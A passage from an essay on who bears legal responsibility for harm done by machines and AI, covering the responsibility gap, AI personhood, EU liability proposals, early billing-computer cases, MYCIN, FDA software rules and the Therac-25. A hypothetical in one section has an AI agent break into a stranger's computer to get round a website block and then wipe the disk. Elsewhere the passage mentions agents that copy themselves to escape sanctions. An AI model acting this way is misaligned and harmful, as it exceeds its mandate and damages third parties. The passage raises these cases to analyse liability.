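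The technician gave the command, and the program carried it out. Anyone who sees the machine as a tool in working order will probably blame the technician first. A defender of the tool view could say the missing confirmation was a design defect.

Nissenbaum proposed making producers strictly liable for defective consumer software, and for other software that greatly affects people, so that they would have to pay damages even without proof of carelessness. Defenders of the tool view could support this without changing their view. The patient's family would not have to prove that the programmer was careless, but they would still have to persuade a court that the program was defective even though it did exactly what its specification required.

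## Two views that give up the label: new bearers of responsibility, or rules that ignore it

Some writers drop the tool label altogether. One group thinks that machines which learn and act alone have stopped being tools, and that the usual ways of finding a responsible person therefore no longer work. Another thinks it hardly matters what the machine is, and would ask who controlled the risk, who could foresee it, who profited from it and who could have prevented the harm.

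### A harm with nobody to blame

The first group owes much to Matthias's *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004. It starts from the ordinary rule for machines. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, people hold the operator responsible for what happens, and if it does not, they hold the manufacturer responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. The operating manual marks the boundary, because it tells the operator what the machine will do and so gives her control over it. (With candles, everyone already knows what the manual would say.)

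The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it. Its maker therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation, and no manual can tell the operator.
3. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it has better information than a person, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
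4. Society cannot do without such machines, because fixed programs cannot handle the same tasks.
5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias supports the second premise by describing how programmers lost control in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. A neural network stores information in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its trainer has to test it to infer what it has learned. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error, and may continue to do so after installation. For example, the elevators in a ninety-floor tower have to keep trying new patterns as traffic changes, and some of those trials will go badly. He regards such mistakes as a necessary part of the method, not a product flaw.

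In one of his examples, a learning elevator leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since it left the factory. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping, it runs into a child.

### Does the conclusion follow?

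A maker that can't control everything a machine does can still limit how badly it can go wrong. The elevator company could not have predicted that particular wait, but it could have predicted that a system learning by trial and error would sometimes strand somebody. It could have programmed the system to send a car to anyone who had waited five minutes. Similarly, the robot's maker could have limited its speed indoors.

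Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. That defense depends on the fourth premise, which is hard to believe about toy dogs. The premise is more plausible for another of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. The designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. If it diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, the programmer may well deserve no blame.

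Even so, the programmer could explain that choice to her, and the clinic could compensate her. The argument is about deserving blame, and Matthias extends it to legal liability because he decided from the start to treat the two together. Yet the law already makes some people pay for harm they could not control. In many European countries, an animal's owner may owe damages for what it does even if the owner was not careless.

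He also argues that statistics don't help to settle responsibility, because they can't guarantee against errors. This holds, he writes, even if 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance. He may be right about blaming someone for a single incident. But a company that knows roughly how often its product fails can decide whether to sell it and how much insurance to buy.

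What people can foresee also changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm" (a program that copies itself) that spread much faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, so it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept that excuse today. On this reasoning, some responsibility gaps last only until a type of failure becomes familiar.

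A more modest version of the argument still holds. Sometimes a learning machine will do harm even though everyone took reasonable care, and nobody will deserve blame. That also happens with ordinary machines. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a hole because of a sandstorm and radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. He expects learning machines to make such cases more common, but the argument cannot show how common they will be.

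Other philosophers have questioned whether the gap exists or matters. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, because people can be held responsible in several ways, and losing one leaves others available. Peter Königs asked in 2022 for a clearer account of when gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. John Danaher thinks some gaps may be worth having. He suggests that handing machines some tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, could spare people a heavy burden. If a program decides which of two patients gets the last hospital bed, the doctors may be relieved, but the other patient's family may still want an explanation from whoever approved the program's criteria.

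### Holding the machine itself to account

Also in 2004, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders proposed widening the class of moral agents to include some programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they would include a program if people could usefully describe it as interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Such a program would be accountable for what it did but not responsible for it. They compared these programs to dogs. A dog can save a life or damage property, and people correct or punish it without holding it morally responsible. People could modify or delete a program that behaved badly, and would feel less pressure to find a human culprit no matter what.

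Being "accountable" here means much less than having to explain oneself to a court. Deleting a program may prevent another accident, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the last one. Deborah Johnson objected that this approach doesn't settle who must deal with a faulty program and make amends. With dogs, that is usually the owner, so the comparison may support the tool view more than it weakens it.

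The philosopher David Gunkel has attacked the tool view more directly, under the name "the instrumental theory". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) retells his example of American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who worked with robots called Packbots. The soldiers gave the robots names and battlefield promotions, mourned them and even risked their lives to protect them, although they knew the robots could not suffer. Gunkel suggests they did this because of the social environment that soldiers and robot had created together. The example is good evidence that people can treat a machine as more than a tool without being confused about what it is, but it is not much help in deciding who should pay if a Packbot injures someone.

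Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so a court could penalise an AI system without anyone giving it a vote or believing it to be conscious. They are most concerned about an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hides behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or withdraw the registration it would need to do business legally.

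One proposal for agents with a known owner is to copy the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner gave to an enslaved person to trade with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A modern agent would be backed by registered capital or insurance. If the law also copied the Roman cap, the owner would gain at the victim's expense whenever the damage exceeded that capital or insurance.

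Leibo and colleagues consider a simpler rule, that every agent must have a human or corporate sponsor, but reject it because the sponsor might die, hide, or argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A legislature can deal with that argument by barring the autonomy defence, as California has done. Sponsors who die or hide are a harder problem, but it is unclear that personhood solves it. Leibo and colleagues admit that a sanctioned agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, which a ship cannot do. Part of their answer is to have the companies that supply the underlying AI models check each agent's registration. Enforcement would then depend on people and firms that courts can already reach.

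Shruti Rajagopalan makes a similar point from history in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as companies, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and declaring it a legal person would not by itself provide one.

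### Europe's "electronic persons"

The idea reached politics in February 2017, when the European Parliament resolved in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* that the more autonomous robots become, the less people can consider them "simple tools" in the hands of a manufacturer, owner or user. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study several ways of paying for damage, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for companies that paid into the fund. The last option was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

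The European Parliament also said that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human. It added that the greater a robot's capacity to learn and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. Matthias argues nearly the opposite, that a machine's learning reduces what its maker can fairly be held responsible for.

In spring 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject electronic personality. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, counted 156 experts from 14 countries who supported it in April. By 8 June it had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), whose author had also signed. Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reported that the experts thought it a mistake to assume that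 nobody could prove liability for damage done by a robot. They also saw no existing model for the new status. They argued that a status based on that of human beings might give robots human rights, while one based on that of companies would presuppose people to represent and direct the robot.

Nevejans and the roboticist Noel Sharkey also feared that manufacturers would use the status to avoid liability, according to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019). Some manufacturers did support it, and supporters argued that it would only put robots on a par with corporations. Mady Delvaux, the member who had drafted the resolution, replied that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked for a study. Her reply fairly answered the complaint about rights but not the one about manufacturers, because limited liability was one of the options on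 her list.

The European Parliament then changed course. In October 2020 it voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which rejected legal personality for AI as unnecessary. Members reasoned that harm from AI is nearly always the result of someone "building, deploying or interfering with the systems". They accepted that a harmful act might be impossible to trace to a particular human decision, so they proposed making the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable without requiring the victim to identify that decision.

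Like the first resolution, this was a request to the Commission, not a law. The Commission proposed a narrower directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which counts software as a product.

### Judging the people behind the machine

By 2020, Parliament was asking who controlled the risk rather than what the machine was. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, develop a similar idea for American law. They start from the problem that many legal rules depend on what a defendant knew or meant. An American public figure who sues over a false statement, for example, must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A program has no such state of mind, so a firm that uses a program to do the same thing might escape liability.

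They propose two remedies, both of which the law already uses for people and companies. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was actually thinking. The program itself owes nothing. The standard applies to the people and organisations behind it, who can be liable in three ways:

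- as principals, for what a program does on their behalf, much as employers are for employees;
- as designers, trainers or supervisors who did the job carelessly;
- as hosts who offer other people a program that foreseeably causes harm.

In general, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a person with a program. If a firm uses AI to manage clients' money in a role where a human adviser would owe the highest care, the firm owes the same care.

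Ayres and Balkin defend the objective standard by arguing that the best reason for the law to consider a person's state of mind is to protect human freedom. Speakers who feared liability for every honest mistake might keep quiet about matters of public importance. Programs have no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not silence them, though it might silence the companies that run them. They partly allow for this by asking designers for reasonable precautions, such as filters, testing and warnings, rather than perfect accuracy. They also leave the ordinary rules mostly in place for a human user who publishes what a program wrote.

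They call programs both "risky agents" and "technologies used by human beings", and little in their proposal depends on which description is right. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise separate an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its actions. Courts could then treat some of the system's actions as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute them to a person or company, without making the system a legal person.

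One difficulty is that Ayres and Balkin do not settle on one standard. They say it might be negligence, strict liability (which requires no carelessness) or the highest level of care, depending on the area of law. The choice decides who bears the loss when everyone has been careful. They also work out only two applications, defamation and copyright. In criminal law, replacing intention with reasonableness could mean punishing people for carelessness, which is much harder to justify than making them pay damages.

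### Enterprise liability

Enterprise liability is the idea that a business should pay for the harm its activities typically cause, even if it was careful. The business profits from the activity, usually knows most about how to make it safer, and can spread the cost through its prices or insurance. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made a famous argument like this in 1944, after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The majority upheld her award on grounds of negligence, but Traynor would have held the bottler liable even without negligence. Similar reasoning helps explain why employers pay for their employees' wrongs.

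Applied to AI, this approach uses the statistics that Matthias set aside. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 causes 20,000 dollars of damage to an outsider. The company cannot predict which tasks will go wrong, but it can expect about ten accidents a year, costing 200,000 dollars in total. It could cover them by charging 20 cents more per task. A safety check that cost 5 cents per task and prevented half of the accidents would save the company money.

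The European Parliament proposed something close to this in 2020 for AI systems on a list of high-risk uses. It compared the operator of such a system to the owner of a car. "Operator" covered the organisation that uses and benefits from the system and, in many cases, the company that keeps supplying its data and support. Both would have to carry insurance, and neither could escape liability by proving it had been careful or by blaming the system's autonomy. A victim could collect the full amount from either, up to 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage. For systems not on the list, operators could avoid liability by proving they had chosen, monitored and updated the system properly.

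Under enterprise liability, it is not always clear which company should be liable. For example, an airline may profit most from a chatbot that only its supplier can fix. Holding both companies jointly liable would protect the victim, but a company could still pay without explaining what happened.

### An agent damages a stranger's computer

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices. One supplier's website blocks the agent. It breaks into a stranger's computer, uses that machine to get round the block, and wipes the disk. The damage comes to 50,000 dollars. The shop owner never asked for this, and the maker, which runs the agent on its own servers, never intended it. (The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, raised a similar question in practice.)

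On Matthias's reasoning, blaming either of them might be unjust, and the stranger would have to hope for public money or insurance. Floridi and Sanders would have someone modify or delete the agent, which protects the next stranger but not this one. Under a Roman-style fund like the one Leibo and colleagues describe, the stranger could claim against money set aside for the agent. In this example, the fund holds 10,000 dollars, pays without proof of carelessness, and caps the maker's liability.

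Ayres and Balkin would examine how the maker designed, tested and restricted the agent. If earlier agents had tried to get round similar blocks, the maker would struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. They might also treat the shop owner as a principal, although a reasonable person who asks for a price comparison would not expect a break-in. Enterprise liability would make the maker pay regardless of how careful it had been. The table omits the shop owner and shows how many dollars the stranger would receive.

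| Rule | Maker was careless | Everyone was careful | Maker has disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped fund, as in the Roman model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Negligence, one of the standards Ayres and Balkin allow | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Enterprise liability | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

The fund does best only when the maker has disappeared, and a legislature could get the same benefit without making the agent a person. It could require the maker to insure the agent before releasing it, as drivers must insure their cars, and let victims claim directly from the insurer. The stranger would then receive $50,000 in all three situations under enterprise liability, if the policy was large enough and still in force. An agent that ran for years after its maker had gone would eventually lose its cover, because nobody would be paying the premiums. Seizing whatever money that agent had earned might then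 be the stranger's only chance of compensation.

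## Billing computers and expert systems: does the label bind the firm that uses the machine?

By the late 1960s many American lenders, insurers and banks kept their customers' accounts on computers. When a customer sued over an error in an account, the company sometimes argued that the computer had made the mistake. Judges usually replied that a computer does what people direct it to do, so the company had to bear the consequences. In these cases, treating the computer as a tool favored customers over the companies that used it.

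### The computer that renewed an insurance policy

The clearest example is *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, decided in 1972 by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, let his State Farm policy lapse in August 1969 by not paying the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he wrote a cheque for six months' cover, posted it to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and went to tell Dame about the accident. Dame picked up the letter at about 1 p.m. He told Bockhorst he was not sure the company would renew the policy, and sent the cheque to State Farm's regional office in Missouri without mentioning the accident or saying when he had received the payment.

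On Monday Dame told a claims adjuster, who told the claims superintendent, who warned the division that handled renewals. The adjuster and the superintendent doubted that the policy covered the accident. Meanwhile, staff entered the payment in the computer in the usual way. The computer had no data on the accident or the time of payment, so it automatically issued a notice renewing the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on 10 October. On 18 November it told Bockhorst that his cover had started only when Dame received the cheque, and later returned the premium.

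Bockhorst faced a claim of more than $10,000, and State Farm asked the courts to declare that it did not have to pay. Under Kansas law, an insurer waived its right to refuse cover only if it gave up that right intentionally and with full knowledge of the facts. State Farm said it had met neither condition. By the time the renewals division heard about the accident, the payment was in the computer and nobody could remove it, so the company called the renewal the unavoidable result of a computer's "inexorable processes".

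The court disagreed. State Farm had conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident. Its employees had also known the facts before the notice went out, and the company could not excuse one department because another had failed to pass them on. Judge Murrah wrote of the machine, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm had to cover the accident.

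Nobody at State Farm had decided to do so. The court combined what the employees knew with what the computer did, and treated the result as an intentional act by the company. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable results of what it does would work similarly. But the ruling depended on the employees' knowledge. If Bockhorst had hidden the accident, State Farm could probably have treated the policy as void, regardless of what its computer had printed.

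### Lenders who believed the computer

The Ford Motor Credit Company, which financed car purchases, lost several cases because its staff trusted the computer over the customer. In *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Hitchcock* (Court of Appeals of Georgia, 1967), it had repossessed a woman's car although she was up to date. According to Chandler's *Computer Transactions* (1977), the accounting department had apparently failed to enter some of her payments. The company kept the car even after seeing evidence that she had paid. It blamed the error on a missing agreement that gave her more time, but the court found that she would not have been behind even without it.

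The jury awarded her punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. In Georgia these required wilful misconduct or something close to it, so an honest bookkeeping error would not have been enough. But two employees had handled her payment and the agreement themselves, and neither claimed to have forgotten. The court upheld the award because the jury could find that they had ignored their own knowledge and "preferred to go by what the computer 'told' them" (the quotation marks around "told" are the court's).

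Kentucky's highest court upheld punitive damages against the same company in *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Swarens* (1969). Chandler quotes the court's statement that trust "in the infallibility of a computer is hardly a defense" when the company had obvious and repeated chances to avoid the error. In Missouri, a jury awarded another borrower $600 for a wrongly repossessed car and $25,000 in punitive damages.

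The lender paid so much in these cases because its employees had acted on the computer's record despite having better information. If they had had no reason to doubt the record, the lender would probably still have had to pay for the car, since an honest mistake does not entitle anyone to take another person's property. But punitive damages would have been much harder to justify.

In 1973 a federal appeals court went further, holding that customers were entitled, at a minimum, to human intervention before losing their gas supply. Chandler describes the case, in which billing errors led an Ohio gas company to cut off several customers automatically. The ruling was an early demand for a human in the loop, though the same court later confined its constitutional reasoning to the facts of the case.

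Banks also used computer records to accuse their customers. Wein's *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (1992) describes a Mr Stagg, who deposited $608 at a cash machine in January and did not notice that the slip was dated March. His bank accused him of theft, and he spent two days in jail. He settled for $50,000, including $19,000 from the bank's president and $1,000 from its vice-president.

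Wein nevertheless argued that some unattended machines were becoming "legal agents" rather than "mere tools". He thought a court might treat such a machine as an independent contractor, like an outside firm hired for a job. Companies are often not liable for a contractor's carelessness, and Wein accepted that this could protect the machine's owner. An injured customer might then have a claim only against the machine, which had no assets to pay it.

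### A breakdown that excused a bank

Under the tool view, the deployer did not always have to pay. American National Bank in Lawton, Oklahoma, switched its bookkeeping to a rented computer on Monday 1 December 1969, after running it alongside the old system for about two weeks. The bank had removed the old equipment over the weekend. At about 10 a.m. that Monday, the computer developed a "memory error" and stopped working.

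A bank that would not pay a cheque had to return it by a midnight deadline. American National had received one cheque with "$72,000.00" in figures and seventy-two dollars in words, and a second, for $120,377.20, arrived on Tuesday. The customer's account could not cover them. When American National's computer broke down, the bank expected a quick repair and waited until Monday evening to send staff to a backup computer two and a half hours away. Its own computer then worked briefly and failed again. American National missed both deadlines, and Port City State Bank, the holder of the cheques, sued it for the money.

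The rules excused a delay caused by war, an emergency or other circumstances beyond a bank's control, provided that the bank had used "such diligence as the circumstances require". In *Port City State Bank v. American National Bank* (1973), the Tenth Circuit agreed with the trial court that the breakdown qualified and that American National had been diligent enough. Port City suggested other ways of meeting the deadlines, such as returning to manual bookkeeping, but the court refused to judge American National with hindsight. The old equipment was gone, and there was no clear evidence that going back to manual bookkeeping would have worked in time.

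The same court had decided *Bockhorst* 21 months earlier, and Judge Holloway sat on both panels. The rulings are compatible. State Farm's computer did what its staff had set it up to do, while American National's stopped working, and a rule on deadlines gave the bank an excuse that State Farm did not have. In both cases the judges looked at what people had done about the machine. The *Port City* judges were generous in not treating the bank's decision to remove its old equipment so early as a lack of diligence.

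Chandler inferred that the court thought computers were not yet reliable enough to make a bank responsible for their breakdowns. On that reasoning, the excuse should have weakened as computers improved, but the federal rule in the eCFR's *Extension of time limits* now explicitly lists an interruption of "computer facilities" among the grounds for more time.

### Customers who sued the makers

A business that lost money because of its computer could try to recover the loss from the maker. One customer of the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary, ordered an automated accounting system to control its stock. The system bought too much obsolete merchandise and produced reports that were too long and full of errors to use. The contract excluded nearly all warranties, and the customer's contract claims failed. But Service Bureau had also represented that the system would be "an effective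 and efficient tool", as Chandler recounts, and a federal court in Minnesota awarded the customer $480,811 for misrepresentation.

In that case the maker was liable because it had used the word "tool" as a promise that the system would work. A contract could still protect a maker. In a New Jersey case against the same company, the court enforced a clause that limited damages to the contract price.

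Makers were also already blaming operators. The Burroughs Corporation had supplied a car dealer with a computer and programs that failed to produce usable accounts. It argued that it had only promised machines and services capable of doing the job, and that they might have failed because the dealer couldn't run complex machinery. The court rejected this in 1973. It suggested that the dealer might only have had to show that it never got the promised accounts, leaving Burroughs to prove that the dealer's staff were at fault. Such a rule would help customers, who seldom know enough about a system to rule out their own mistakes.

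### MYCIN and the program as adviser

State Farm's computer issued the renewal notice without anyone approving it, whereas expert systems were supposed to leave the decision to a professional. *Expert systems* are programs that combine a store of specialist knowledge with IF-THEN rules to reach a conclusion such as a diagnosis, as *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* explains. One of the most famous was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to identify infections and recommend antibiotics.

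MYCIN worked backwards from a question. To identify the bacterium causing an infection, it searched for rules that could answer the question, then for the facts those rules needed, and prompted the doctor for any that were missing. A rule might treat a certain shape and reaction to a stain as moderate evidence that a bacterium from the patient's blood was a particular species. Each conclusion had a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence supported it.

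If two rules pointed to the same species with positive certainty factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Factors of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the second rule closed half of the remaining gap to certainty. The program then chose drugs to cover every species that seemed likely enough, accounting for the patient's allergies and other details. A doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the relevant rules.

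In a 1979 study, specialists rated MYCIN's treatments for ten meningitis cases acceptable 65 percent of the time, without knowing which recommendations came from the program. Stanford's infectious-disease faculty scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. But hospitals never used MYCIN routinely. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1987, found that "few, if any" programs had an active role as consultants to physicians.

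Developers had practical reasons to present such programs as advisers. MYCIN's rules covered some infections in detail but nothing else in medicine, so a doctor had to notice when a case fell outside them. Only doctors had a licence to prescribe, and they were unlikely to welcome a program that overruled them. Calling the programs advisers also suited developers legally, because it left a trained person between the program and the patient.

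Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked who should use medical programs and what legal status a program has when it gives medical advice. Miller had helped build one such program, a diagnostic system called Internist-1. There were almost no court decisions on the question, so lawyers had to reason from existing rules. A doctor who followed bad advice from a program would probably face an ordinary malpractice claim, much as if the advice had come from a textbook. The program's maker would not usually face strict liability.

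Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, warned that doctors might also be liable for failing to use an accessible system that reduced the risk to patients. Together, these rules gave doctors a reason to consult the program and left them responsible for what it recommended.

*The wizard behind the curtain* rejects the comparison between an expert system and a textbook. A textbook sets out information for the reader to apply, while an expert system combines one patient's symptoms and test results into a likely diagnosis, usually without showing how. The paper therefore argues that the programmer is acting as a provider of care. The complaint about secrecy does not fit MYCIN, which could show its rules, but the point about individual patients does, because MYCIN could recommend the wrong antibiotic for a particular patient and a textbook cannot.

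Goodman, Cushman and Miller (2014), in *Ethics in Biomedical and Health Informatics*, still held that software should not be allowed to overrule a human decision, because trained people remained best able to care for patients. That principle preserves the doctor's authority, which is the usual reason for holding the doctor responsible.

### How "adviser" became a legal category

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applied the same idea in its 1987 draft policy on computer products. The draft exempted several kinds of software from the requirements to register and to notify the agency before sale. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* lists products that allow "competent human intervention" among them. The FDA had in mind programs whose output a clinician could check and interpret before it affected anyone's health. It repeated the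 policy in a 1989 draft.

Congress made a narrower version law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* sets out four conditions that software must meet to fall outside the legal definition of a medical device:

- It does not process medical images or certain signals, such as those from diagnostic tests.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
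- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The last condition requires more than a doctor's presence. The dosing program that recommended 50 milligrams instead of 5 might qualify if it showed the doctor the patient's weight, the formula and its source, because she could then find the error herself. If it showed only the dose, it probably would not qualify.

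Under an early FDA draft's strict interpretation, the professional should be able to reach the same recommendation without relying primarily on the software. *Genetic database software as medical devices* reports the concern that complex algorithms are "eroding" the exemption's meaning, because reviewers cannot meaningfully second-guess the results. A hospital can give a doctor a list of the 200 measurements behind a prediction, and she may still be unable to check it.

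The FDA issued a final interpretation in 2022. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions that were not in the statute and discouraged innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), say the agency did not ask for public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that, as one of the changes, the agency will choose not to enforce its requirements against certain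 prediction software.

The weakness of all these versions is that they depend on what the maker intends the software to do, and a busy doctor may use it differently. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the same problem in European device law, where the line between "informing" and "driving" a clinical decision depends on the product's intended purpose, although its real influence depends on how doctors use it. A maker that calls its program an adviser can therefore gain a regulatory advantage even if doctors accept nearly everything the program recommends.

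A patient injured by exempt software can still sue, and the maker may even lose a defence. Makers of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review can often block state-law injury claims, but makers of software that is not a device have no such protection.

### Product or service?

A patient who sued the maker of an expert system also faced the problem that strict liability applied to defective products and generally not to services. This mattered because, as *Computer Software and Strict Products Liability* (1983) explains, a plaintiff suing for negligence might have to find the mistake in the program, while under strict liability the defect might be obvious from the accident itself, as when a robot drops its load halfway across the room.

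Organisations that used computers were easier to hold liable. In 1969 the Arizona Supreme Court upheld a claim by a motorist injured at a junction where a faulty "computer-type control" had turned all the traffic lights green at once. The highway department was negligent because it had no programme of preventive maintenance. The motorist did not have to show who had made a mistake in designing the control.

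Some people argued that software was not a product because it was intangible, or because programmers provided a service, as architects do. *Computer Software and Strict Products Liability* replied that some courts had applied strict liability to electricity, which is also intangible. It considered the service question more difficult, because a company could sell thousands of identical copies of one program and write another for a single customer.

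The most useful comparison came from aviation. Jeppesen turned government data into charts for pilots. The words and figures on its approach chart for Las Vegas were correct, but two drawings appeared to use the same scale when one covered three miles and the other fifteen. A Bonanza Air Lines plane crashed on its approach there in 1964. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated the chart as a defective product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld a verdict against Jeppesen over a crash in Alaska, although the government had supplied the dangerous procedure on that chart.

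The court explained the limits of these rulings in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people had relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, partly because publishers might otherwise be afraid to share information. It said aeronautical charts were different because they were "highly technical tools", comparable to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

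By "tool", the *Winter* court meant something that people use for a specific job and depend on to work, such as a chart. Calling something a tool in this sense exposes its maker to strict liability. When HeartWise called its program a "screening tool", however, it meant that physicians were responsible for interpreting the results. An expert system is hard to class with either a compass or a mushroom guide, because it gives advice, as a book does, but calculates that advice for one patient. The court's remark about software was an aside that other courts did not have to follow.

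### How the maker of the Therac-25 answered its customers

No court decided whether the software in the Therac-25 radiation machine was a product, because the injured patients' lawsuits ended in settlements. Most of what is known about the machine's maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), comes from Leveson and Turner's investigation.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it could deliver a massive overdose. Earlier models had independent hardware to prevent this. AECL left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, and its 1983 safety analysis did not account for programming errors.

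After a patient in Georgia suffered a severe burn during treatment on a Therac-25 radiation machine in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could have delivered the beam without spreading it out properly. AECL replied that it could not. After an overdose in Ontario that July, the company suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the failure, but it made changes and claimed they had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported an injury from December 1985, AECL wrote back that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused it.

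In March 1986 a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt something like an electric shock while the screen displayed "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers said the machine could not overdose anyone and suggested an electrical fault in the building. An outside engineering firm found none. Three weeks later the same error appeared during another patient's treatment, and both men died from their overdoses.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator worked out what had happened. She had typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. If an operator finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the software did not register the change. An experienced operator who typed fast was therefore more likely to trigger the fault. AECL could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be quick.

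AECL responded to the early reports mainly by denying that the machine could be at fault, though this accident could easily have been described as the operator's mistake, since she had typed the wrong letter. In the Yakima case, the company cleared the operator as well, which left the patient's burn unexplained. Because AECL was so confident in its product, a hospital physicist and an operator had to find the error. Five more patients received overdoses after the Georgia hospital first asked whether the machine could have caused its patient's burn. The last was in Yakima in January 1987, from a different software fault.

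## Autopilots and driver assistance: can the person left in charge control the machine?

When a plane or a car steers itself, the law usually still keeps a pilot or driver in charge. It treats the machine as that person's tool and holds them responsible for what it does. This seems fair if they can notice a problem and correct it in time, which the operators of the Therac-25 could not do.

### The pilot in command

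The first successful autopilot flight was in New York in 1913. Lawrence Sperry's device used a gyroscope to sense the plane's position and a motor to move the cables that controlled it. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traces how journalists, regulators and courts viewed such machines. A 1916 headline said that a similar device "makes airships foolproof". In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic automatically, following instructions on punched cards. *Time* magazine reported that the plane's electronic equipment was known as "the Brain", and that most of the crew had little to do and played cards or read.

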